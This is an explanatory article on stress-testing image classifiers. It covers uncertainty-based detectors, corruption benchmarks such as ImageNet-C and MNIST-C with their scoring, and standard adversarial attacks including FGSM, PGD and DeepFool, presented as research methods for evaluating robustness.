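# Test input generators for deep learning and their use in evaluating uncertainty-based detectors

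## What is a stress test for a neural network, and what is an uncertainty-based detector?

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. A stress test evaluates the network on inputs designed to expose wrong behaviour, such as photographs with added fog or blur. A test input generator is a program that makes such inputs automatically. An uncertainty-based detector runs alongside a deployed classifier, gives every incoming input a score, and rejects predictions that are too uncertain to trust. Researchers use generated inputs to compare these detectors, mostly on image classifiers.

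### The softmax output

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "horse" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts "cat", the class with the largest value.

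Networks tend to be overconfident, so 0.67 should not be read as a 67% chance of being right, as Lust and Condurache (2020) warn in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*. The formula also cannot give the answer "none of these", because the values must add up to 1 over the known classes. Unlike a square-root function, which can raise an error when it receives a negative number, an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car returns an animal, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*.

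### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

Developers normally train a network on part of their labelled data and report its accuracy, the percentage of the remaining inputs that it classifies correctly. Both parts come from the same source, so this accuracy describes performance on nominal inputs, meaning ordinary inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Accuracy can drop even on new data collected to match the original. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard photograph collections, built by closely following the original procedures. The models' accuracy dropped significantly on the new sets, although their ranking stayed almost exactly the same.

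The ranking also becomes unreliable when the test data differ more from the original. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the ordinary ImageNet test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On strongly brightened versions, the average fell only to 60.7%. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set did not reliably predict which copy would perform best on a given corruption. This is consistent with the 2019 result, which compared different models on data close to the original, whereas D'Amour and colleagues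 compared near-identical models on data far from it. They attribute their finding to underspecification, meaning that training can produce many different networks that score equally well on held-out data, and nothing in the procedure selects the one that will perform well on other kinds of data.

D'Amour and colleagues define a stress test as a check on a "contract", an explicit statement of how the network should behave. Some compare performance across subgroups of an existing test set, such as patients with different skin types. Others measure average accuracy on a shifted test set, such as the pixelated images. A third kind compares the network's outputs for matched versions of a single input. Most generators work in one of the last two ways.

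How much a stress test reveals depends on how closely it resembles the conditions the network will meet. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained 18 classifiers to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on X-rays from another. Where real performance fell, simple changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur underestimated the drop. Even the best of these, sharpening, produced performance changes that correlated only weakly with the real ones (r = 0.30). The correlation was much stronger (r = 0.93) when a generative model re-rendered the images to look like the second scanner's output. On mammograms, the correlation for re-rendered images was lower (r = 0.69), and they understated the drop. The generative model also had to learn from images taken on the second scanner,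 so the method cannot test a condition that nobody has yet recorded.

### The oracle problem

A tester must compare the network's outputs with correct answers, but a newly generated image doesn't come with a correct answer. Software engineers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of 144 papers, companies usually pay outside firms to label data by hand, which can be expensive.

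The survey also covers substitutes that take less effort. One is a metamorphic relation, a known link between a change in the input and the resulting change in the output. Because sin(x) equals sin(π − x), a tester can run a sine program on x and π − x and report a bug if the results differ, without knowing what either result should be. Similarly, a self-driving car's steering angle should stay roughly the same when the tester adds rain to the camera image. A tester can also run several networks on the same input. If they disagree about the class, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which, and a mistake that all of them make goes unnoticed.

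Most generators start from a seed, which is an input (or the compressed code for one) whose label is known, and alter it slightly on the assumption that the label stays the same. Suppose that a generator bends one stroke of a handwritten 5 and the network classifies the result as a 3. The generator records a failure, but this is correct only if the altered image still shows a 5. If the image now shows a 3, the network was right and the failure is a false alarm. If the image is now a scribble, there was no right answer to give. Keeping the label unchanged is called label preservation. Riccio and Tonella showed generated images to 220 human assessors and found that the label is not always preserved.

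### The detector pattern

Testing cannot bring a network's error rate to zero, so some errors will occur in use. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual precaution, an uncertainty-based detector, which they call a supervisor and other authors call a monitor. The detector computes an uncertainty score D(x) for the input x and compares it with a threshold T. If D(x) is below T, the rest of the system uses the prediction. Otherwise, the system discards the prediction and takes a safe action instead. For example, a self-driving car can switch on its warning lights and slow to a stop, a diagnostic program can pass the scan to a doctor, and a customer service program can ask the user for more information.

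The simplest score is 1 minus the largest softmax value. For the "cat" above it is 0.33, so a threshold of 0.4 accepts the prediction and a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) states the same rule in terms of confidence (accept if the largest softmax value reaches the threshold, abstain if not) and treats it as the standard baseline. The rule fails when the network is confident but wrong, because the error is accepted and reaches the rest of the system without warning.

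What a detector should catch is less settled than the pattern suggests. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, whose test case is a network that finds the runway during landing, separate three jobs:

- checking that the system is operating under the conditions its designers specified;
- rejecting inputs that differ from the training data;
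- rejecting inputs on which this particular model will fail.

A system's operator cares most about the last of these, and unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for it, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues, conversely, that high uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity and that larger models and datasets do not close the gap. Shin and Kim report that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse than the largest softmax value at predicting a classifier's mistakes. A claim that one detector beats another therefore means little unless the reader knows which task they were tested on.

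A bad prediction does not always lead to an accident. Weiss and Tonella note that, with few exceptions, researchers evaluate detectors by the mispredictions they catch, although detectors are meant to prevent failures of the whole system. Even a detector that catches every misprediction is of little use if the system's fallback is dangerous.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Weiss and Tonella distinguish two reasons why a prediction may be uncertain, and illustrate them with handwritten digits. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input itself. For example, one image shows a shape that could be a 1 or a 4. More training would not help, because the image doesn't contain enough information to tell which the writer meant. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited training and could be reduced with better data or training. One example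 is a digit on a slightly disturbed background, which a person can read easily but a network may fail on if its training data contained no such backgrounds. Another is the Roman numeral IV, which is unambiguously a 4, but which a network trained only on Arabic numerals can't recognize.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a scan shows a type of implant that was rare in the training data, a human expert can label it, and the developers can add it to the next round of training. If the scan is of a familiar kind but contains too little information to decide, the program should report a probability, which the patient can use to decide whether to have more tests. If the file is not an ultrasound image at all, the program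 should refuse to answer and raise an alert.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less sound in theory. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces its popularity in machine learning to work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017, and finds contradictions in the division. Researchers also classify the same causes differently; Lust and Condurache count the shortcomings of the training sample as aleatoric, while Weiss and Tonella count them as epistemic. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case where the evidence has ruled out all but two models, which make contradictory predictions with complete certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models remaining.

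*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither category. It is not aleatoric, and no amount of data from the conditions of use reduces it, but one observation obtained in a different way removes it. The Roman numeral is a rough example. A million more digits from writers who never use Roman numerals would teach the network nothing about IV, while an example from elsewhere might. The definition above still holds because it includes better data, not only more data. Lust and Condurache observe that in practice it is often impossible to tell which kind of uncertainty caused a given error, and most detectors measure the two together.

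### Kinds of difficult input

The table sets out the kinds of input that appear in stress tests, with nominal inputs for comparison.

| Kind of input | Who or what alters it | Does the alteration depend on the model? | Does a correct label exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nobody | No alteration | Yes |
| Corrupted | A predefined operation, such as blur, noise or added rain | No | Yes, the seed's label, if the corruption is not too strong |
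| Adversarial | An algorithm that makes slight changes until the model errs | Yes | Yes, the seed's label, if the changes stay small |
| Out-of-distribution | Often nobody: the input is of a kind that is rare or absent in the training data | Not necessarily | Usually, as with the Roman numeral; not if the input is also invalid |
| Invalid | Often nobody: a tester borrows it from another task, or a generator damages a seed beyond recognition | Not necessarily | No |
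| Ambiguous | The writer or the scene, or a generator that blends two classes | No, if it is to serve for comparing detectors | More than one label has a nonzero true probability |

The rows overlap. Weiss and colleagues, for example, treat corrupted and adversarial images as varieties of out-of-distribution input.

Researchers define "valid" and "invalid" inputs in incompatible ways. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) defines a valid input as one within the software's input domain, so whether an image is valid depends on where that domain ends. Weiss and colleagues note that some researchers call an input invalid whenever it lies outside the training distribution, even if it plainly belongs to one class. By that definition, the Roman numeral is invalid. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human can confidently assign it a label from the task, which,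 read strictly, would exclude the shape that is either a 1 or a 4. From here on, an input is invalid only if an expert could assign it none of the task's labels, so the Roman numeral and the ambiguous shape both count as valid. Validity also differs from realism, since a crudely edited photograph of a dog can look absurd and still show a dog.

The meaning of "out-of-distribution" varies just as much. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it as an umbrella term for novelties, anomalies and outliers. Weiss and colleagues' definition requires that the network generalise badly to such inputs, while Dario and colleagues want to separate unfamiliarity from failure. From here on, the term means an input of a kind poorly represented in the training data, whether or not the network gets it wrong.

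### Finding faults and comparing detectors

A developer may use a generator to find faults in a network before releasing it. Researchers may also use generators to compare detectors, but inputs that are useful for finding faults can make that comparison misleading. The comparison requires a set of difficult inputs that a detector should reject and a set of nominal inputs that it should accept.

A generator is better at finding faults if it adapts to the network under test and keeps only the inputs that the network gets wrong. But other networks can handle some of those inputs correctly. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small shift in the inputs, aimed at one trained model, could triple its error while barely affecting another model that performed equally well on ordinary inputs. Detectors ranked on such inputs may therefore rank differently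 on another network.

Test inputs can bias a comparison of detectors if they were selected using a detector's own techniques. Before Weiss and colleagues made their ambiguous images, Mukhoti and colleagues had produced a set by generating many digits and filtering them with two techniques for predicting misclassification. Weiss and colleagues call this procedure circular because detectors use similar techniques, so the filter may favour detectors that resemble it over others. Adversarial inputs can also bias a comparison. An attack that stops as soon as the predicted class changes tends to leave the largest softmax value low, so a softmax detector catches it easily. A stronger attack can push the wrong class close to 100% and make the same detector useless. Both attacks expose a fault, but the choice between them could change the result of a comparison of detectors.

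Conversely, some inputs can test a detector even though they cannot expose a fault in the network. An invalid input has no right answer, so it cannot reveal a wrong one, but a detector should reject it. If a shape is equally likely to be a 1 or a 4, even a perfect classifier will be wrong about it half the time. Such errors give the developer nothing to fix, but a detector should still flag the input.

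## How are corruption benchmarks built, and what do they measure?

A corruption benchmark is a labelled test set that its designers have damaged in advance. They run a fixed program over every image, for instance one that adds blur, and keep the original labels. Anyone can then download the damaged images and count how many a classifier gets right. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern with two such sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a collection C of corruptions:

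E_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here f is the classifier, x an image, y its label and c a corruption drawn from C. The definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, whereas an adversarial test measures the worst case. The published scores weight all corruptions equally, so a user whose camera encounters fog every week but never frost gets a score for a mix of conditions that the camera will not see.

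### The four standard sets

ImageNet-C contains 15 corruptions in four categories.

| Category | Corruptions | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, haze, strong daylight |
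| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, local distortion, enlargement, file compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five levels of severity. Applying them all to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images produces 3.75 million images (*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, 2019). CIFAR-10-C applies the same process to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, producing 750,000. The designers added random variation where possible, so each foggy image has its own fog cloud.

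Hendrycks and Dietterich illustrate severity with a photograph of a frog and impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image. At severity 1 the frog is easy to see. The specks grow denser with each level, and by severity 5 they are dense across the whole picture. All five copies keep the label "frog". Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the benchmark's corruptions as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing", so the label may no longer hold at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

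Mu and Gilmer (2019) dealt with this problem in *MNIST-C* by choosing one severity for each corruption. They started with 31 corruptions of MNIST's handwritten digits and tuned each so that it lowered a network's accuracy but a person could still read the digit. They then kept 15 that were realistic, varied and not redundant, meaning that networks did not succeed and fail on them in the same way. Seven are adapted from ImageNet-C. Others suit digits better, such as shearing, shifting, a stripe of inverted pixels, or a zigzag drawn across the image. They checked the labels by eye and report that a person could easily classify most of the images their network got wrong.

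A single tuned severity doesn't make the corruptions in MNIST-C equally hard. A simple network that scored 99.2% on clean digits averaged 91.2% on the corrupted ones, with 98.3% under shot noise but only 56.3% when the digits were shifted.

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) introduced Fashion-MNIST-C, the first corrupted version of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing. The benchmark combines selected MNIST-C corruptions with flips and rotations, which Weiss and Tonella added because nearly all the original garments face the same way. A shirt keeps its label when turned upside down, but the same rotation would turn a 6 into a 9. Whether an alteration preserves the label therefore depends on the task as well as the alteration, so designers have to recheck a list of corruptions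 before using it on a new dataset.

### Mean corruption error

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption c, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the baseline:

CE_c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mCE is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. The invented figures below use only two corruptions.

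| Network and corruption | Error at severities 1 to 5 (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| New network, noise | 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 260 |
| AlexNet, noise | 62, 72, 80, 90, 96 | 400 |
| New network, brightness | 25, 26, 28, 32, 39 | 150 |
| AlexNet, brightness | 44, 46, 49, 53, 58 | 250 |

The new network's corruption error is 260/400 = 65% for noise and 150/250 = 60% for brightness, so its mCE is 62.5%. This figure is relative to AlexNet's errors; the share of these images that the new network misclassifies is 41%. Dividing by the baseline stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes mistakes on easy corruptions raise mCE more. Removing 40 points from the noise sum would lower the noise corruption error by 10 points, while the same reduction in the brightness sum would lower the brightness corruption error by 16.

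A network can achieve a low mCE by being more accurate on all images, damaged or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. If the clean error is 20% for the new network and 40% for AlexNet, the subtraction over five severities removes 100 points from each of the new network's sums and 200 from each of AlexNet's. The relative errors are then 160/200 = 80% for noise and 50/50 = 100% for brightness. Their average is 90%, so most of the new network's apparent robustness came from its higher accuracy on clean images.

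The real 2019 results were similar. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the mCE fell to 76.7%. But ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105%, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. Some larger designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

### Why the images are fixed in advance

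The corrupted images are made before anyone chooses a network to test, so their construction cannot favour one network or detector. Weiss and Tonella prefer corrupted to adversarial inputs for this reason. They compared methods that rank test inputs so that the most likely mistakes come first, a task similar to a detector's. One method, DeepGini, computes its score from softmax values, so it benefits from weak adversarial attacks just as a softmax detector does. In its inventors' experiments with adversarial digits, DeepGini scored above 98% on a scale where random ordering gets 50%. It scored 87.8% when Weiss and Tonella tested it on a mixture of ordinary and MNIST-C digits.

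A fixed set also lets researchers compare results published years apart if they use the same files, which they do not always do. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure were already in circulation, and names the source of the AlexNet figures it divides by. The official images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. Applying the corruptions directly in memory avoids this damage and can produce different scores, especially on fine-grained noise.

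### When the test corruptions leak into training

Developers can train for a corruption benchmark when its list of corruptions is public and fixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on their 15 test corruptions and supply four extra ones for tuning. To measure the effect of such training, Mu and Gilmer trained their digit network further on each of 15 corruptions separately and tested it on the same corruption. Mean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 99.2%, as good as on clean digits. When they trained on all the candidate corruptions except the one under test, the mean reached only 92.6%, and accuracy on striped digits fell from 91.5% to 75.4%. A high score after training on the test corruptions is therefore almost no evidence that a network can handle new kinds of corruption.

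Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training may not be enough. Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the training images, and some of these alterations resemble the test corruptions. For example, superimposing several slightly shifted copies of a photograph looks much like motion blur. To examine how much this matters, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common alterations.

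To measure how closely an augmentation resembled a corruption, they passed images through a separate trained network before and after each alteration and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer. They defined the distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption as the gap between the corruption's average change and that of the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They used the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. In a preliminary test, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Networks tended to make fewer mistakes on a corruption when their training augmentation was closer to it, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, though not for brightness.

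Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to see whether improvements on ImageNet-C carried over to different corruptions. They made 30 new corruptions, kept the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with default training performed about equally well on both benchmarks. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any special augmentation method performed.

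| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Improvement over default (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1, then 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds square patches of noise to training images, lost nearly all of its advantage on ImageNet-C-bar. Methods that mix many kinds of alteration kept more than half of theirs, so the progress on ImageNet-C was partly real. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as their architecture or a larger training set, showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, so it is unlikely that ImageNet-C-bar is simply harder. The choice of corruptions still matters a great deal. Without two of the ten, Patch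 Gaussian's error would have been 57.2%, against 57.4% for default training.

Since then, training data from the web has become the main source of leakage. Many vision models now learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures, some of which are already blurred, noisy, foggy or badly compressed, and no rule about augmentation can keep these out. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found close matches to ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, one such collection, and tested 58 vision models. On a version of ImageNet-C simplified to 16 classes, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% even as severity rose, and the scores of the better models levelled off. A high score no longer shows whether a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions or has seen these ones before. For models trained on such data, the corrupted images are no longer out-of-distribution.

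LAION-C, the replacement that Li and colleagues propose, contains more than 130,000 images and uses six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five levels of intensity. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs, another covers it with stickers, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. LAION-C separates strong models from weak ones better than other common benchmarks do. Across nine models trained on web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on the others.

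Li and colleagues also showed the images to 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers overall. The designers set the highest distortion level so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than guessing. Where people can only guess, their answers can't confirm that an image has kept its label, which is the usual test. Further training on the same distortions raised one large model's accuracy on the sticker images from 24.6% to 67.4%, so the images still contain usable information, though perhaps not information that a person would use.

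### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural shifts?

Even an uncontaminated score is of limited use if artificial corruptions have little to do with real-world conditions. To test whether they do, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, as in ImageNetV2, the closely matched new ImageNet test set described in the previous section.

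More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so Taori and colleagues first removed this effect. They fitted a trend line through 78 ordinary models to predict accuracy on the shifted set, β, from accuracy on the standard set. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. If the line predicts 78% for a model and the model reaches 76%, ρ is −2 points, even if other models score lower. Among the models with special robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). Several models did very well on the corruptions but had no advantage on the new photographs. Only more varied training data helped across several natural shifts, and it helped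 inconsistently.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disputed the conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, arguing that ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in many unspecified ways, which may not include blur or snow. They therefore collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Augmentation also helped on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where DeepAugment with AugMix cut ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%.

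But augmentation barely helped when they tested a network on photographs from a different country. They trained the network to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. Its error rose from 27.2% to 56.7% on shops in France, and the best augmentation method only reduced this to 55.4%.

The two groups' results are compatible. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over only when the real change looks like the synthetic one, which fits both the blurry photographs and the French shops. Taori and colleagues limit their claim to the average over many corruptions, and they found that some, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural shifts better than others. An ImageNet-C score is reasonable evidence of robustness to blur and similar damage to an image's texture, but poor evidence of robustness to new places or new kinds of object. The only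 direct evidence from real damage concerns blur, since neither group tested real fog or frost.

Synthetic corruption can also be simpler than real corruption. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) points out that ImageNet-C's motion blur always follows a straight line, whereas a hand-held camera can shake in any direction during an exposure. For the chest X-rays in the previous section, simple changes to brightness or blur underestimated the harm done by a real change of scanner.

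### Rendered and real-camera sets

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that let a network keep adjusting to the images it receives, still treats the original benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, as standard tests. Researchers increasingly use other benchmarks alongside them. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a training method, reports results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, a 2022 set of 12 corruptions that draw on the three-dimensional structure of the scene. It also applies the 15 original corruptions to ImageNetV2, which tests a model on new photographs and corruptions at the same time.

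Other researchers use a camera instead of simulating corruptions. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a studio in which a computer shows ImageNet pictures on a large screen and photographs them. The computer also controls two ceiling lamps and the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images. Each photograph keeps the label of the picture on the screen, and its noise and blur come from a real sensor.

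However, a screen gives off its own light, so the lamps affect the photograph less than they would with an ordinary object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 30,000 photographs taken on automatic exposure and 162,000 on manual settings. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), this set uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, up from two in the earlier set, and the manual photographs cover all 27 combinations of three sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures. Some of those combinations can leave a picture almost black or white, so real-camera sets need the same label check as synthetic ones. They also vary only light and exposure, and the object photographed is still a flat ImageNet picture.

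The newest criticism is that synthetic benchmarks group corruptions for the designer's convenience and not by how an image forms. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) makes this criticism, though it accepts that the benchmarks are effective stress tests. In ImageNet-C's "weather" category, for example, fog lies between the object and the camera, frost sits on the lens, and brightness depends on daylight, so an engineer cannot tell from the category average which part of the system to fix.

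### What graded severity offers for testing detectors

Weiss and Tonella require an uncertainty score to rise strictly with the likelihood that the prediction is wrong. A single test set can show whether wrong predictions receive higher scores than right ones, and a set with five severities also shows whether scores rise as worsening conditions cause more errors. Suppose that a classifier's accuracy on foggy images falls from 75% at severity 1 to 30% at severity 5. If its average uncertainty barely changes, a threshold chosen on clear images will miss most of the additional errors. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) reported an encouraging early result on blurred images, where networks made unreliable predictions but with low confidence.

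Severity levels are a poor scale for evaluating uncertainty because the same level can affect accuracy differently for different corruptions. In *SwordBench*'s tests of CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity 3, but shot noise did so only from severity 4. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing uncertainty with measured accuracy instead of severity. MNIST-C has only one severity for each corruption, so a tester can compare uncertainty with accuracy across its 15 corruptions but cannot follow a single corruption as it gets worse.

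A bad detector's average score can also rise with severity. If a detector measured only the amount of noise in an image, its scores would follow severity perfectly, but it would reject a noisy frog that the classifier labels correctly just as readily as one that the classifier mistakes for a toad. The tester therefore also has to check whether, within each severity level, misclassified images receive higher scores than correctly classified ones.

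Counting every corrupted image as one that the detector should reject can make a detector look worse than it is. Mu and Gilmer's network classified 91% of MNIST-C correctly, so a detector that correctly accepted all of those digits would look almost useless under this rule.

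## How do adversarial generators produce inputs, and how does their strength affect detection?

An adversarial generator, usually called an attack, slightly changes a correctly classified image until one particular network misclassifies it. Most attacks rely on the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel showing how fast the network's error would grow if that pixel became brighter. Training already computes gradients to adjust the weights, so an attack can obtain them with little computation.

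### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the network's weights and J the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. ∇ₓJ is the gradient of J with respect to the image, and the sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its sign.

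For example, a classifier with two input features might compute z = 2x₁ − x₂ and give class A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the two-class form of softmax. The input (1, 0) belongs to class A and has z = 2, so the classifier predicts A with a confidence of 0.88. The loss is minus the logarithm of A's probability, and its gradient at this input is −0.12 × (2, −1), or (−0.24, 0.12). FGSM therefore lowers the first feature and raises the second, which reduces z by 3 for each unit of ε. With ε = 0.7, the input becomes (0.3, 0.7) and z is −0.1, so the classifier predicts B with a confidence of 0.52. Increasing ε to 1.5 gives (−0.5, 1.5), where z is −2.5 and the confidence in B is 0.92.

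These steps are about as large as the input itself, so they are not slight. Images need much smaller steps because they have many more features. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a sign step can change z in a linear classifier by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of features. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and an average weight size of 0.1, a step of 0.026 cancels a z of 2. Random noise of the same size does much less, because its effects on z tend to cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

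In the experiments, pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the digits were still readable with ε set to 0.25. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. So even a single step can produce errors that a confidence-based detector would miss.

Published versions of the formula differ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) prints it with a minus sign because the attack there reduces the loss for a wrong class chosen in advance. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) omits the sign function from its printed formula. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, treats the version without the sign function as a separate method, which sets no common limit on the change to each pixel.

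### Repeated steps

FGSM computes the gradient once, but a neural network's gradient changes as the image changes. The basic iterative method, from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The Clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated steps within this limit, but starts from a random point inside it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports a test of whether the starting point matters, with PGD run from 100,000 random points for each image. The final losses were close together, which suggests that a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

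An iterated attack also needs a stopping rule. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2020), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish a version that stops as soon as the prediction changes from one that completes all its steps. In the two-feature example, if ε is 1.5 and α is 0.15, the prediction changes at the fifth step, with a confidence of 0.56. If the attack continues to the tenth step, the confidence reaches 0.92. When a paper reports only the attack's name and ε, readers can't tell which version it used.

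### DeepFool

DeepFool looks for the shortest move that changes the prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier, where the shortest route runs at right angles to the decision boundary, the line on which both classes are equally likely:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

Here f(x) is the classifier's raw output (z in the example), w is its list of weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. For the input (1, 0), the move is −(2/5) × (2, −1), or (−0.8, 0.4). This puts the input exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the move by 1.02 to cross it. The classifier then predicts B with a confidence of 0.51.

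DeepFool moves the input a straight-line distance of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the smallest sign step that works. But DeepFool changes one feature by 0.82, while the sign step changes each feature by at most 0.67. So which attack makes the smaller change depends on how the tester measures distance. Benchmarks usually limit either the straight-line distance (ℓ₂) or the largest change to any one pixel value (ℓ∞).

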